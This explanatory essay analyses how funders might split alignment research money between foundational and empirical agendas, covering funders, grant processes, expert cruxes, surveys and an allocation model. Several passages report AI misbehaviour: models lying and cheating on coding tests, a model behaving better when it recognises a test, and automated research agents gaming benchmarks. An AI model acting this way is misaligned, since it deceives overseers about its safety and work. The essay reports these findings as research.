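# How to divide alignment research funding among rival agendas when experts disagree

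## Alignment research, its funders and the money to be divided

Alignment research is work on making AI systems, including systems more capable than people, reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Foundations, governments and AI companies pay for it. They divide the money among research programmes based on quite different ideas of what the problem is, and researchers in one programme often think another cannot succeed however much money it gets. Funders still have to decide how much each programme gets, usually without the training to judge the dispute and possibly before any result could settle it.

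Developers train a language model on text, reward the answers they prefer and test the result, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. A model that behaves well in the tests may have learned what its developers wanted, or it may have learned what earns approval under test conditions. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs a grant programme on this problem. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes the field as asking how to build AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human control. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* splits the work into two challenges. The first is to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and the second is to design systems that don't attempt them. Researchers often call the first "AI control". It is a borderline case under the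 definition above, since a well-guarded system may still pursue the wrong things, but grantmakers tend to pay for both kinds of work from one budget.

### Agendas, foundational and empirical

An agenda is a research programme with its own account of the problem, methods and route to a solution. For example, the catalogue *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) has an entry for "pragmatic interpretability". Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a trained network. The agenda's account of the problem is that researchers can catch safety failures without reverse-engineering a whole network. Its methods are light tools that they can try on concrete tasks now, and its route to a solution relies on monitors that detect, for example, a model's hidden goals.

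Interpretability is an empirical agenda, meaning one that experiments on existing models. In a typical experiment, a researcher records the numbers inside a model while it answers questions, then trains a small classifier, called a "probe", to tell from those numbers alone whether an answer is deceptive. Training and testing for honesty is another empirical agenda. The researcher builds tasks in which lying would give the model an advantage, such as a coding job where it could hide a failed test, then counts the lies, changes the training and counts again. Both kinds of experiment produce a result as soon as the run finishes, and other people can repeat them.

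Researchers pursuing a foundational agenda seek theory or proofs meant to hold for future systems. One example is the theory of debate, a form of scalable oversight (the supervision of systems that outperform their supervisors). In a debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge, in the hope that exposing a flaw in a false argument takes less ability than finding the truth unaided. Theorists would like an "asymptotic guarantee" for debate, meaning a proof that, with enough training time and data, the chance of unsafe behaviour falls to a tolerably low level. Resolution, a new nonprofit that Geoffrey Irving leads with researchers from UK AISI and the research group Timaeus, notes that such guarantees exist for some learning algorithms but not for neural networks. Its researchers do not expect to prove one for neural networks. They plan instead to prove guarantees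 under stated assumptions about training, and to bring actual training as close to those assumptions as they can. Even then, there is a known gap, because a debate may have a safe equilibrium that no practical training run reaches.

Researchers in agent foundations, a more abstract agenda, study idealised agents mathematically. They ask, for instance, what it means for a system to have a goal, or under what conditions a system that can modify itself would leave its off-switch working. Much of this work requires no AI model.

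Much research falls between these poles, and UK AISI orders its priority areas on a gradient from most theoretical to most empirical. For example, it funds Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who are working on the theory of a training algorithm whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution and will test it experimentally at meaningful scale. Resolution also combines theory and experiment. The distinction still matters to a funder because the two kinds of agenda produce different evidence at different times. Resolution criticises most safety methods at AI companies as reactive, meaning that they work but give no principled account of when they will stop working. That criticism comes from people raising money for the alternative, but it does show what foundational researchers think they offer, which is confidence before anyone builds the dangerous system.

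### Who pays, and how much

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its money comes overwhelmingly from the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, according to TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). According to its own *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. August accounted for $352 million of the 2026 total.

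The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that holds a large stake in the company OpenAI, has far greater assets and a much shorter record. A tax filing valued that stake at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The foundation's grants for all causes came to about $41 million that year. Its safety work falls under a programme called AI resilience, run by the OpenAI cofounder Wojciech Zaremba. In June 2026, Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the programme was finalising more than $130 million in grants. TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* reported in December that the foundation had approved $1 billion in commitments across all its giving over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars.

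Figures for several smaller funders come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest by a platform that itself handles small grants. Many of them are Manifund's best guesses from public information. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grant rounds for the investor Jaan Tallinn, whom Moskovitz joined as a second funder in 2026. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) gives the fund's own figure for its 2025 round. Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka announced in July 2026, similarly pools money from several donors. Schmidt Sciences is the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt. The UK-led Alignment Project pools public, corporate and charitable money. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* puts its first-round awards at over £27 million, to more than 60 projects.

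| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | What the figures cover | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million committed | Over $1 billion in commitments expected | Technical AI safety, security, fieldbuilding | Coefficient Giving |
| OpenAI Foundation, all programmes | About $41 million in grants | $1 billion approved in eight months, several hundred million paid | All causes, including disease research | Slashdot; TMTPost |
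| OpenAI Foundation, AI safety | None | Over $130 million close to agreement in June; $250 million estimated for the year | AI resilience, of which model safety is one part | Zaremba; Manifund |
| Longview Philanthropy | Over $60 million directed | $200 million as a target, on a page since taken down | AI safety | Manifund |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34.92 million in expected payments | $63.64 million in expected payments, main round only | Mostly risks from AI, including policy | Survival and Flourishing Fund; Manifund |
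| Lightcone Commons | Not yet operating | About $45 million expected from the first round | AI safety and related projects | Manifund |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million, an estimate | Academic AI safety research | Manifund |
| Alignment Project | Over £15 million available at launch | Over £27 million awarded, including the launch money | Alignment research | UK AISI; UK AISI |

These figures count money at different stages. Money is announced when a funder says publicly that it means to give it, committed when the funder approves a grant to a particular recipient, perhaps with conditions, and paid when the recipient has it. Fortune (2026) reported the OpenAI Foundation's $1 billion in March as a pledge for the coming year; by December the foundation had approved grants to that value and paid some of them. The $25 billion that Zaremba also mentions for AI resilience and disease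 research "in the years ahead" has only been announced.

Announced totals can overstate the money available in a given year. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far, to Resolution, has a headline figure of $160 million. Resolution describes this as a base of $108 million plus $52 million that depends on successful hiring and on its need for computing power. Commitments may also cover several years. Coefficient Giving cites more than $70 million for Redwood Research, a laboratory known for AI control, to spend over two years. Recommendations are less firm than commitments. According to Manifund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund cut the recommended total for its 2026 main round by about $1.4 million in the weeks after announcing it, and publicly withdrew one grant.

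Most of the totals cover much more than alignment research. Zaremba lists four areas under AI resilience: model safety, defence against pandemics, defence against cyberattacks, and AI's effects on young people. Tallinn's priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund include liability laws and the certification of datacentres. Lightcone Commons' first round included $275,000 for a prediction market. Only the Alignment Project's row in the table is for alignment alone, and no row separates foundational from empirical work. Finding out how the field now splits its money between the two would require classifying the grants one by one.

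The rows also can't be added up to a total, because the funding sources overlap. Moskovitz's money reaches the field through Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (about $29 million of the 2026 main round, according to Manifund) and Lightcone Commons. Schmidt Sciences contributes to the Alignment Project, and OpenAI the company contributes £5.6 million to it. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) shows the overlap from the recipient's side, listing Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the backers of a single research organisation.

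Funding for alignment research may grow. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects new AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. TNW notes that this projection covers all causes and depends on Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares. A fall in AI valuations would reduce that amount.

### How funders find grants and decide on them

Staff at the largest funders seek out people to fund. Coefficient Giving finds most of its grantees through its own research, and Longview and the Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic work in much the same way; Macroscopic does not answer most unsolicited proposals. This method can be very quick. A typical grant at Coefficient Giving now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, the organisation approved $10 million for an institute to draw leading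 mathematicians into AI safety. Resolution's grant took six weeks. Staff may also encourage a grantee to ask for more, or recruit a founder for an organisation that does not exist yet. The method is limited by staff time, which Coefficient Giving names as its main constraint. A less visible limit is that a handful of people's view of the field determines where staff look.

In an open call, the funder publishes its questions and anyone eligible may apply. For the Alignment Project, UK AISI scored every submission on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the strength of the team. It helped shortlisted applicants refine their plans and budgets, then sent full proposals to expert reviewers and a moderation board. It received over 800 applications and awarded 60 grants of £50,000 to £1 million each. Open calls reach people a grantmaker might never have met, including the economists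 Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who are applying the theory of incentives to AI. They are also slow and irregular. Schmidt Sciences closed two AI safety calls in May 2026 and another in August, and Manifund found that no winners had been announced by 1 November. UK AISI considers a similar programme in 2026 unlikely.

Some donors rely on part-time recommenders, outsiders who know the field and evaluate applications for a few weeks or months. Twelve served in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, which used the S-process. In this process, recommenders state how much good further money would do, and software turns their answers into grants. Lightcone Commons has confirmed fifteen evaluators for its own version and aims to run a round every month. Donors can get a wide range of opinion this way without hiring anyone. But the recommenders have other jobs, and some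 have friends or colleagues among the applicants.

Regranting goes further by giving part of the budget to other people, who make grants on their own judgement. Manifund gives money to such regrantors, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund has around 40 "Speculators", each with roughly $400,000 to $500,000 to award outside the normal timetable. Organisations can also regrant, and Resolution will pass on a small part of its own grant to alignment researchers elsewhere. A regrant needs to convince only one person, which suits unusual or urgent projects but offers little protection against a bad choice.

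Many funders mix these methods. Coefficient Giving often seeks out grantees itself, but it also runs open calls for training programmes and events and invites prospective founders to contact it.

### Why the choice is hard

Alignment researchers have no agreed measure of progress. An honesty experiment might cut a model's rate of lying from 10% to 2%, and a theorist might prove that debate is safe under four assumptions. Each result is progress by the standards of its own agenda, but there is no agreed way to compare them. Even within one agenda, it can be hard to tell whether there has been progress. A model may lie less because it has become more honest or because it has become better at recognising the test, and a theorem may rest on an assumption that no real training run satisfies. Resolution, which intends to have AI systems do much of its research, treats telling real progress from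 apparent progress as a central difficulty. It concedes that even its formal proofs would benefit from experimental tests, because they are about simplified theories.

Even with a good measure, the difficulty would remain, because the systems that matter most do not exist yet. Funders want methods that will work on AI more capable than people in every area, but researchers can only experiment on existing systems. UK AISI warns that methods that work for today's models may not work for later ones. Empirical researchers are betting that future systems will resemble present ones closely enough for the lessons to carry over, while theorists are betting that their mathematics will describe whatever future systems turn out to be. Neither group can run the decisive experiment until those systems exist, and the answer may then come too late to be useful.

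Nobody knows how much time alignment researchers have. The head of AI grantmaking at Coefficient Giving writes that transformative AI, meaning AI with very large effects on society, may arrive within the next few years, but calls the projection uncertain. The organisation has therefore set one team to plan for an early arrival, while its others hedge across different dates. The date affects which agenda to fund. A theoretical programme that needs ten years is close to worthless if only three remain. If twenty remain, that programme looks like the better choice, because tools fitted to the models of 2026 may be obsolete long before they are needed.

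Automation makes the estimate harder still. Resolution's founders argue that AI can now speed up theoretical work, and cite AI models' progress in mathematics, including the disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane. If they are right, ten years of theoretical work might take three. But they also say they are not confident automation will work in time, and that they know of no single line of attack that is highly likely to succeed. One reason OpenAI gives for paying outsiders to pursue approaches that complement its own is that the future of AI will not unfold exactly as anyone predicts. Such uncertainty is a fair argument for funding several agendas, but not a basis for deciding how much each should get.

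### A funder with $100 million a year

Suppose a funder has $100 million a year to spend only on alignment research. That budget is realistic, since Manifund expects Macroscopic and the Astralis Foundation, a European grantmaker, to each grant up to about that much in 2026, though across wider fields. The funder is considering two agendas. Researchers on the foundational agenda want to prove that oversight by debate stays safe as AI systems become more capable than their judges. Those on the empirical agenda want to build probes for deception and to train and test existing models for honesty.

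The field has dozens of agendas, and its organisations often work on several at once. This example uses two distinct agendas, which are enough to show the difficulty, and a $100 million budget, so that each percentage point is $1 million. The funder sets the shares once a year. It has a small staff and consults outside advisers. Some of them believe experiments on today's models will reveal almost nothing about the systems that matter, while others believe the proofs will be completed only after those systems exist, if ever. Both groups know the field better than the funder. Other donors already support both agendas.

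## Stating what the rival camps disagree about

Suppose one of the funder's advisers calls the foundational agenda hopeless. The adviser may mean that the proofs will come too late, that they won't apply to real systems, or that experiments will be enough without them. News that AI has sped up mathematics should sway an adviser who worries about time, but not one who thinks experiments are enough. The funder therefore needs to find the cruxes, which are the questions whose answers would change which agenda a person favours.

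In their own writing, the camps repeatedly disagree about four key questions: whether findings on present models carry over to far more capable ones, whether theory goes astray without experiments, whether anyone can finish the theoretical work in time, and whether an agenda speeds up AI capabilities along with safety. Researchers do not always divide the same way on each question, and some expect little from either experiments or theory.

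### Whether findings on present models carry over

Researchers train and test present models mostly on tasks that people can check. Once a model surpasses people, they can no longer check it reliably, and all the evidence so far comes from before that point. In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Geoffrey Irving compared this to training a Go program against an opponent of fixed strength. The program learns to exploit that opponent's weaknesses and then loses badly to a strong player. He also recalled Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that mostly avoided racist remarks when it answered factual questions. After its developers trained it to write poems as well, it readily wrote racist ones.

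Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early centre of agent foundations, are more pessimistic. Some experiments suggest that a model's good behaviours go together, so that one direction in its internal activity represents something like goodness. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they reply that such a direction only correlates with real goodness. It might, for example, give too much weight to social consensus. A superintelligence that pushed hard in that direction, they argue, would bring about a bad outcome.

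*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* makes the most sweeping version of the argument. It argues that nobody would study the computer opponents in a shooting game from 2000, or an early network for reading handwritten digits, to learn how a language model works. The comparison with game opponents is weak because programmers wrote those by hand. The digit reader is a fairer comparison, but it counts partly against the argument. By studying early image networks, researchers learned that small, deliberate changes to an input can fool these networks, and language models turned out to have a similar weakness.

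Jan Leike of Anthropic makes the best case for the empirical side in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). During 2025, developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for results. Some theorists had predicted that this would produce deceptive agents, and early models did lie and cheat on coding tests. But between May and November, Anthropic's models improved on automated audits, in which one AI tries to provoke misbehaviour in another and a third judges the outcome. Fairly simple additions to the training data cut one serious kind of misbehaviour to almost zero.

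Leike concedes that this is alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models do. He answers that researchers do not have to align a superintelligence themselves; they need a trustworthy AI that is about as good as they are at alignment research, which can then work on the harder problem. The plan would then depend on that AI, so Anthropic's safety researchers consider sabotage by such systems worth addressing soon. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* (2026) objects that the plan relies on untried methods, and that people will find it harder to tell whether it is working as they hand more of the work to AI.

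Leike's colleague Evan Hubinger likes the plan but thinks people must also work on the hard problems themselves. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he notes that the misaligned models seen so far were easy to catch because they wrote out their bad intentions in their reasoning. He worries most about training on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, which reward a model for gathering money and influence. Developers had done little of this training at the time. One respondent argues that current models do provide some evidence about the hard part, because older theories predicted that artificial intelligence would look like a ruthless optimiser and it has so far looked more human.

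Irving, Leike and Hubinger agree that present models are the easy case, but they disagree about whether methods developed there, with help from AI researchers, can solve the hard case. One incident shows how hard the evidence is to interpret. Anthropic's tests found a misbehaviour rate of 0% in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model had become good at recognising tests. When researchers suppressed the internal signal for that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and his team rightly count this as a success for interpretability. But the researchers could recognise misbehaviour when they saw it, and they might not be able to with a superhuman model.

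### Whether theory goes astray without experiments

Nanda's team argues that researchers easily fool themselves, and offers its own work as an example. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features in the hope that people can interpret each one. The team measured progress by how accurately the features reproduced the original activity. The scores improved, but nobody knew what a given score meant for safety. The team had also predicted that classifiers built on these features would work better on unfamiliar inputs, but they mostly did not. It now wants every project to have a "proxy task", a test on current models whose result would change the researchers' minds about their progress towards the real goal.

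The warning seems to apply more strongly to theory, because a theorist may have no outside test. But the sparse autoencoder work, which was experimental, shows that a bad measure can mislead people for a year, and this can happen in either agenda. Google DeepMind's researchers admit that proxy tasks can mislead too. A lie detector that catches only models that openly write "I should lie now" could score perfectly and miss every model that lies strategically.

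A reply to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* defends curiosity-driven theory by pointing out that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their discoveries would change the world. But Newton could check his theory against the observed motions of the planets, while alignment theorists have no superintelligence to observe. A funder also has to choose among living theorists without knowing which of them will make comparable discoveries.

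Research on debate offers a more useful example. While Irving was at OpenAI, he hired Beth Barnes, who ran debates in which people argued about physics problems before a judge who had not seen the background. Barnes found and fixed several ways to cheat, but got stuck on one. A dishonest debater could win with a false argument so long and tangled that neither side could find the flaw. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Irving says it is easy to describe mathematically, has no known good solution, and threatens any method in which AI systems help people supervise AI.

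An experiment with people, involving no AI, exposed a gap that theorists had missed. Theoretical work then showed how far the problem extended. This is a reason to favour foundational proposals that budget for testing their assumptions, and it suggests that such tests can be cheap.

### Whether theory can be finished in time

Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) that almost all progress in deep learning had come from experiments and "dumb hacks", and that he expected alignment to progress the same way. Limited time makes this doubt about theory more pressing. Irving thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive within two or three years, while Nanda's team wants research to pay off within about ten and particularly values work that pays off in two to five. Resolution itself acknowledges that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet changed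 how developers train the largest models.

Soares argues in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* that at least some parts of a powerful AI's design will have to rest on a theory that works on the first high-stakes attempt. He also believes that without a mature science of AI, it is prohibitively difficult to build an institution that can tell real solutions from fake ones. A funder could accept his view of experiments and the need for a theory, yet still decide that a grant for theory has little chance of producing one.

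Resolution's founders made the best case for working on theory now when they launched the organisation in 2026. They note that AI agents have been able to run experiments since late 2025, and that frontier models have more recently begun to do research in mathematics. But automated researchers can produce far more results than people can judge, so the founders need good filters, and proof is an unusually good one because each step either follows or does not. They write that, for choosing which automated research to pursue, "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". Irving adds that developers can automatically reward a model for a correct proof, which is one reason models improve faster at mathematics than at work that calls for judgement.

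The founders plan to alternate between theory and experiment, so that each may catch mistakes the other misses. They do not need a complete theory. Irving would count it as a success to show, in a simplified setting, that one training method breaks and another works, and then to persuade an AI company to try the second. A proof that a popular method fails would also be useful. Partial results may also combine. For example, learning theory might show how training could reach the safe outcomes that debate theory describes. Irving says AI companies do hardly any theory because decades of machine learning have taught them that experiments work.

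Resolution's founders give the disproof of Erdős's conjecture about distances as their main example from mathematics. In that work, an AI system worked on its own through a large set of well-defined problems. The founders expect automated alignment research to start differently, with people and AI agents taking turns to build one large body of work. They also say that current models are worse than the best human researchers at judging which theorems are worth proving.

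A proof checker, a program that verifies each step of a proof, confirms only that a conclusion follows from the stated definitions and assumptions. That is enough for a conjecture like Erdős's, because mathematicians already agree on what it means. An alignment theorem must also describe a real system. For example, an AI might prove that if the honest debater can always find the flaw in a false argument, the judge will accept a false answer at most 1% of the time. A checker might pass every line of the proof, but Barnes's debaters would still violate the assumption, and the checker would not detect this.

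Resolution's founders concede that their theories are simplified and write that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. Irving says that nobody can yet prove that scalable oversight works even in a toy setting. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, which he wrote with Bowkis, Buhl and a third colleague, warns of a deeper problem. It argues that AI systems doing alignment research could produce convincing but catastrophically misleading safety assessments without meaning to, because much of that research consists of "fuzzy" tasks that are hard to supervise. John Wentworth, an independent researcher on the foundational side, had earlier argued in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025) that plausible but worthless work from AI is a bigger danger than deliberate sabotage. This objection applies to Leike's plan at least as much as to Resolution's.

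Automation also speeds up experiments. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's researchers set AI agents to improve scores on benchmarks for alignment failures, and caught them cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method so that random variation might raise its score, and others built training data that imitated the benchmark. Neither trick would work on a proof checker, which supports Resolution's point about filters. But the rate of detected cheating was low, and Leike lists several kinds of experimental alignment work in which researchers can already measure progress. Foundational work clearly has a better chance now than in 2023, but it is much less clear that its chances have improved more than those of empirical work.

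### Whether an agenda also speeds up capabilities

Soares thinks that most research that helps people point an AI at a goal also helps them build a more capable one. He expects a science of AI to make AI more powerful well before it solves alignment. This concern applies to foundational research, since a better theory of how networks learn could also help developers train them more cheaply. Agent foundations carries less of this risk because it is further from training. Within empirical work, a probe for deception adds little to what a model can do, while training for honesty makes the model a more reliable product.

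Automation may make the problem worse. A comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* points out that companies can judge capabilities research by objective measures such as revenue, whereas people have to judge alignment by their own fallible opinions. Capabilities research may be easier to automate, in which case the tools Resolution builds to speed up its theorists could help capabilities researchers more. Resolution plans to publish openly and quickly, after a dual-use review.

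AI companies already spend enormous sums on capabilities, so a grant's effect on capabilities is only what it adds to the discoveries they would make anyway. Most projects would probably add little. The amount varies more between projects than between the two agendas, so it gives the funder little reason to prefer one agenda as a whole.

### What surveys of experts show

Some funders avoid ranking agendas. UK AISI, for example, tells applicants not to infer anything from how much detail it gives each of its priority areas. The most detailed source for a ranking is *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), conducted for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. It invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of AI reliability and security, and 53 did so between December 2024 and March 2025.

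Respondents chose the broad categories they knew and rated, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed with two statements about the areas within them. The importance statement was that solving an area's core problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability statement was that about $10 million more over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score out of 25. They left out 29 areas with too few ratings and ranked the other 76.

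| Area | Rank | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating deception, scheming and related behaviour | 3 | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 13 | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.50 | 7–8 |
| Control mechanisms for untrusted models | 15 | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.00 | 4 |
| Debate | 32 | 4.10 | 3.50 | 14.35 | 10 |
| Formal verification of AI systems | 54 | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11.80 | 11 |
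| Embedded agency (agents that are part of their own environment) | 59 | 3.55 | 3.09 | 10.96 | 11 |
| Feature and circuit analysis (reverse-engineering networks) | 60 | 3.43 | 3.17 | 10.86 | 6–7 |

Empirical work generally ranks higher in the table, but the reasons differ by area. Debate scores slightly higher than AI control on importance but ranks 17 places lower because it scores worse on tractability. Embedded agency, a topic in agent foundations, scores low on both. Feature and circuit analysis is an exception, since it is empirical but among the lowest-ranked areas.

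The tractability statement disadvantages slow research, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge, because a theory that needs five years will show little after two. Foundational researchers mostly worry about losing control of a superintelligence, but the threshold for severe harm also covers far smaller disasters. The survey also closed before AI could do research mathematics, so its tractability scores cannot reflect Resolution's argument.

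The samples are also tiny. Only three people rated the importance of the top-ranked area, which concerns how new abilities emerge as models grow. Because different people rated different areas, a high rank may just mean that an area's specialists are optimistic. The averages also hide some sharp disagreements. Ratings of feature and circuit analysis had a combined variance of 2.56, when the most a five-point scale normally allows is about 4, compared with 0.29 for research on detecting hidden capabilities. A funder can't tell from an average of 3 whether all the raters are lukewarm or half see a breakthrough and half see a waste of money.

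A newer poll bears on only one premise of the empirical agenda. *What is the alignment community thinking* (2026), from CaML, a research group that works on compassion in AI, reports on 15 questions that drew 1,444 votes from an online community. Of those who voted on whether deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools, 84% agreed that they will. A panel of 14 researchers was split, averaging +0.4 on a scale from −5 to +5. Neither group represents the field, and one critic counted about five panellists who work mainly on animal welfare or digital minds. People who agree with the statement may still want to fund interpretability, because a tool that catches some deceptive models may be worth having.

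An older survey suggests that the camps disagree despite knowing each other's opinions. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* found that alignment researchers doubted that the field was on track and thought its agendas left many plausible approaches uncovered. Yet they predicted quite accurately which directions their colleagues considered promising. Telling each camp what the other believes is therefore unlikely to settle much.

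### Turning a crux into numbers

Importance and tractability each mix two judgements. An adviser may give debate a low score for importance because experiments will make it unnecessary, or because a proof would change little even if they didn't. A low score for tractability may mean that the agenda will probably fail, or that it already has all the money it can use. The funder can separate these by asking each adviser for four estimates:

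- the chance that the agenda's premise is true
- the chance that the agenda succeeds if the premise is true, at its present level of funding
- the value of success, less any harm from faster capabilities
- the proportion by which more money would raise the chance of success

Their product is the expected good from the extra money. Suppose an adviser gives these answers about an extra $10 million for either agenda, counting success as 100 points.

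| Estimate | Crux that bears on it | Empirical | Foundational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the premise is true | Whether findings carry over | 70% | 30% |
| Chance of success if it is | Whether research stays on track and finishes in time | 20% | 10% |
| Value of success | Whether the work speeds up capabilities | 100 | 100 |
| Rise in the chance of success from $10 million more | None of the four | 5%, from 20% to 21% | 20%, from 10% to 12% |
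| Expected good from the $10 million | | 0.7 points | 0.6 points |

This adviser thinks the empirical premise is more than twice as likely to be true as the foundational one and expects the empirical agenda to succeed twice as often, yet the next $10 million would do almost as much good in the foundational agenda. If the adviser then read about AI's progress in mathematics and raised the estimate of theorists' chance of success from 10% to 15%, the foundational figure would rise to 0.9 and overtake the empirical one, even with every other estimate unchanged, including the adviser's view on whether present models are informative.

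Hubinger's essay shows that keeping such estimates separate lets readers see which evidence changed each one. At the start of 2024, he estimated the chance of catastrophe from three ways in which training might produce a misaligned model: 5–10% for training on text alone, 10–15% for reinforcement learning that brings out a bad persona, and 20–25% for reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks. By November 2025, he had cut the first estimate to 1–5% because larger models trained only to predict text had not turned into agents with goals of their own. He still considered the third the most worrying because developers had barely tested it.

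Advisers should give ranges as well as single numbers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts of AI progress came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Estimates such as a 10% or 15% chance of success are very rough, so the funder should check whether small changes to them would change which agenda it prefers.

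For its first estimate, the funder in the example gives 70% credence to worlds where the empirical agenda is the one that helps, because lessons from present models carry over well enough. It gives the other 30% to worlds where they don't and only the foundational agenda helps. The funder assumed these figures rather than taking them from a survey.

The 70% and 30% figures leave out worlds where neither agenda makes a difference because alignment turns out to be easy or hopeless. Money spent in those worlds changes nothing, so a funder can set them aside. One who gave them 20%, and the other two kinds 56% and 24%, would still end up with 70% and 30%. The figures also leave out worlds where the agendas succeed only together. That omission matters, because Resolution's founders are betting on something close to that.

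## Setting each agenda's share of the budget

A funder with $100 million and 70% credence in the empirical agenda might give it the whole budget, because each dollar seems more likely to help there, or give it $70 million to match the credence. Either could be right, because the best split also depends on how quickly each agenda runs out of good uses for money. Under plausible assumptions about that speed, the empirical agenda should get anywhere from $58 million to the full $100 million.

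### Why spread the money at all

Suppose the funder cares only about making success as likely as possible. If each additional million dollars raised an agenda's chance of success by as much as the previous million did, the empirical agenda would be the better choice for the hundredth million as well as the first, and the foundational agenda would get nothing.

Diminishing returns are the main reason to split the budget instead of giving it all to the agenda most likely to succeed. The first grants go to the strongest researchers and projects, and later grants go to ones the funder would have rejected at first. At some point the next dollar does more good in an agenda less likely to succeed. Agendas may also complement each other. For example, a proof that debate is safe might hold only if a probe can detect one kind of cheating. Work on an agenda can also reveal whether it deserves more money.

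The case for splitting the budget doesn't depend on disliking risk. A cautious investor accepts a lower average return to avoid large losses, but the funder faces no such trade-off. The example has only two outcomes, success and failure, so anyone who prefers success should choose the split that makes it most likely. A funder might still distrust its own credences and want a split that does equally well whichever camp is right. Economists call this preference "ambiguity aversion", and acting on it usually lowers expected results.

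Little of investors' theory of diversification carries over to alignment funding. The theory starts from estimates of how far different assets rise and fall together, which investors take from years of prices, and nobody has a comparable record of how alignment methods fail. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much this matters, using ten safeguards that each have a 10% chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if they fail independently, but 10% if they always fail together.

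When investors neglect a company, its shares become cheaper and therefore more attractive. A funder has no similar signal that an agenda is short of money, so it has to estimate the marginal value of funding each one. The benefits of different agendas also don't simply add up as an investor's profits do, because the agendas share one outcome. If probes and honesty training made superhuman AI safe, a later proof that debate is also safe would add little.

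### Calculating the shares

Let x be the amount, in millions of dollars, that the funder gives the empirical agenda. In worlds where that agenda is the one that helps, suppose its chance of success is 1 − e^(−x/c). The number c, also in millions, describes how slowly returns diminish. Spending c million brings the chance to 63%, and spending twice as much brings it to 86%. If the same curve applies to the foundational agenda, the overall chance of success is

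0.7(1 − e^(−x/c)) + 0.3(1 − e^(−(100−x)/c))

Take c = 50. The first million adds about 1.4 percentage points if it goes to the empirical agenda and 0.6 if it goes to the foundational one, so the empirical agenda should get it. Its marginal value falls as the money accumulates, and after $42 million the next million there also adds only 0.6 points. From then on the funder should treat the agendas equally and give each half of the remaining $58 million. The result is about $71 million for the empirical agenda and $29 million for the foundational one. In general, the marginal values are equal when

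x = 50 + (c/2) ln(0.7/0.3)

With c = 50, this split gives a 66.3% chance of success, compared with 63.2% for an even split and 60.5% for the empirical agenda alone. The even split's chance is the same whichever camp is right, so a funder who distrusted its credences could choose it and give up about three percentage points. Giving the empirical agenda any amount between $60 million and $80 million comes within one point of the best result.

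The table gives the best amount for the empirical agenda, in millions of dollars, for other values of c and other credences.

| Speed of diminishing returns | 60% credence | 70% credence | 80% credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 20 (fast) | 54 | 58 | 64 |
| c = 50 | 60 | 71 | 85 |
| c = 100 | 70 | 92 | 100 |
| c = 200 (slow) | 91 | 100 | 100 |

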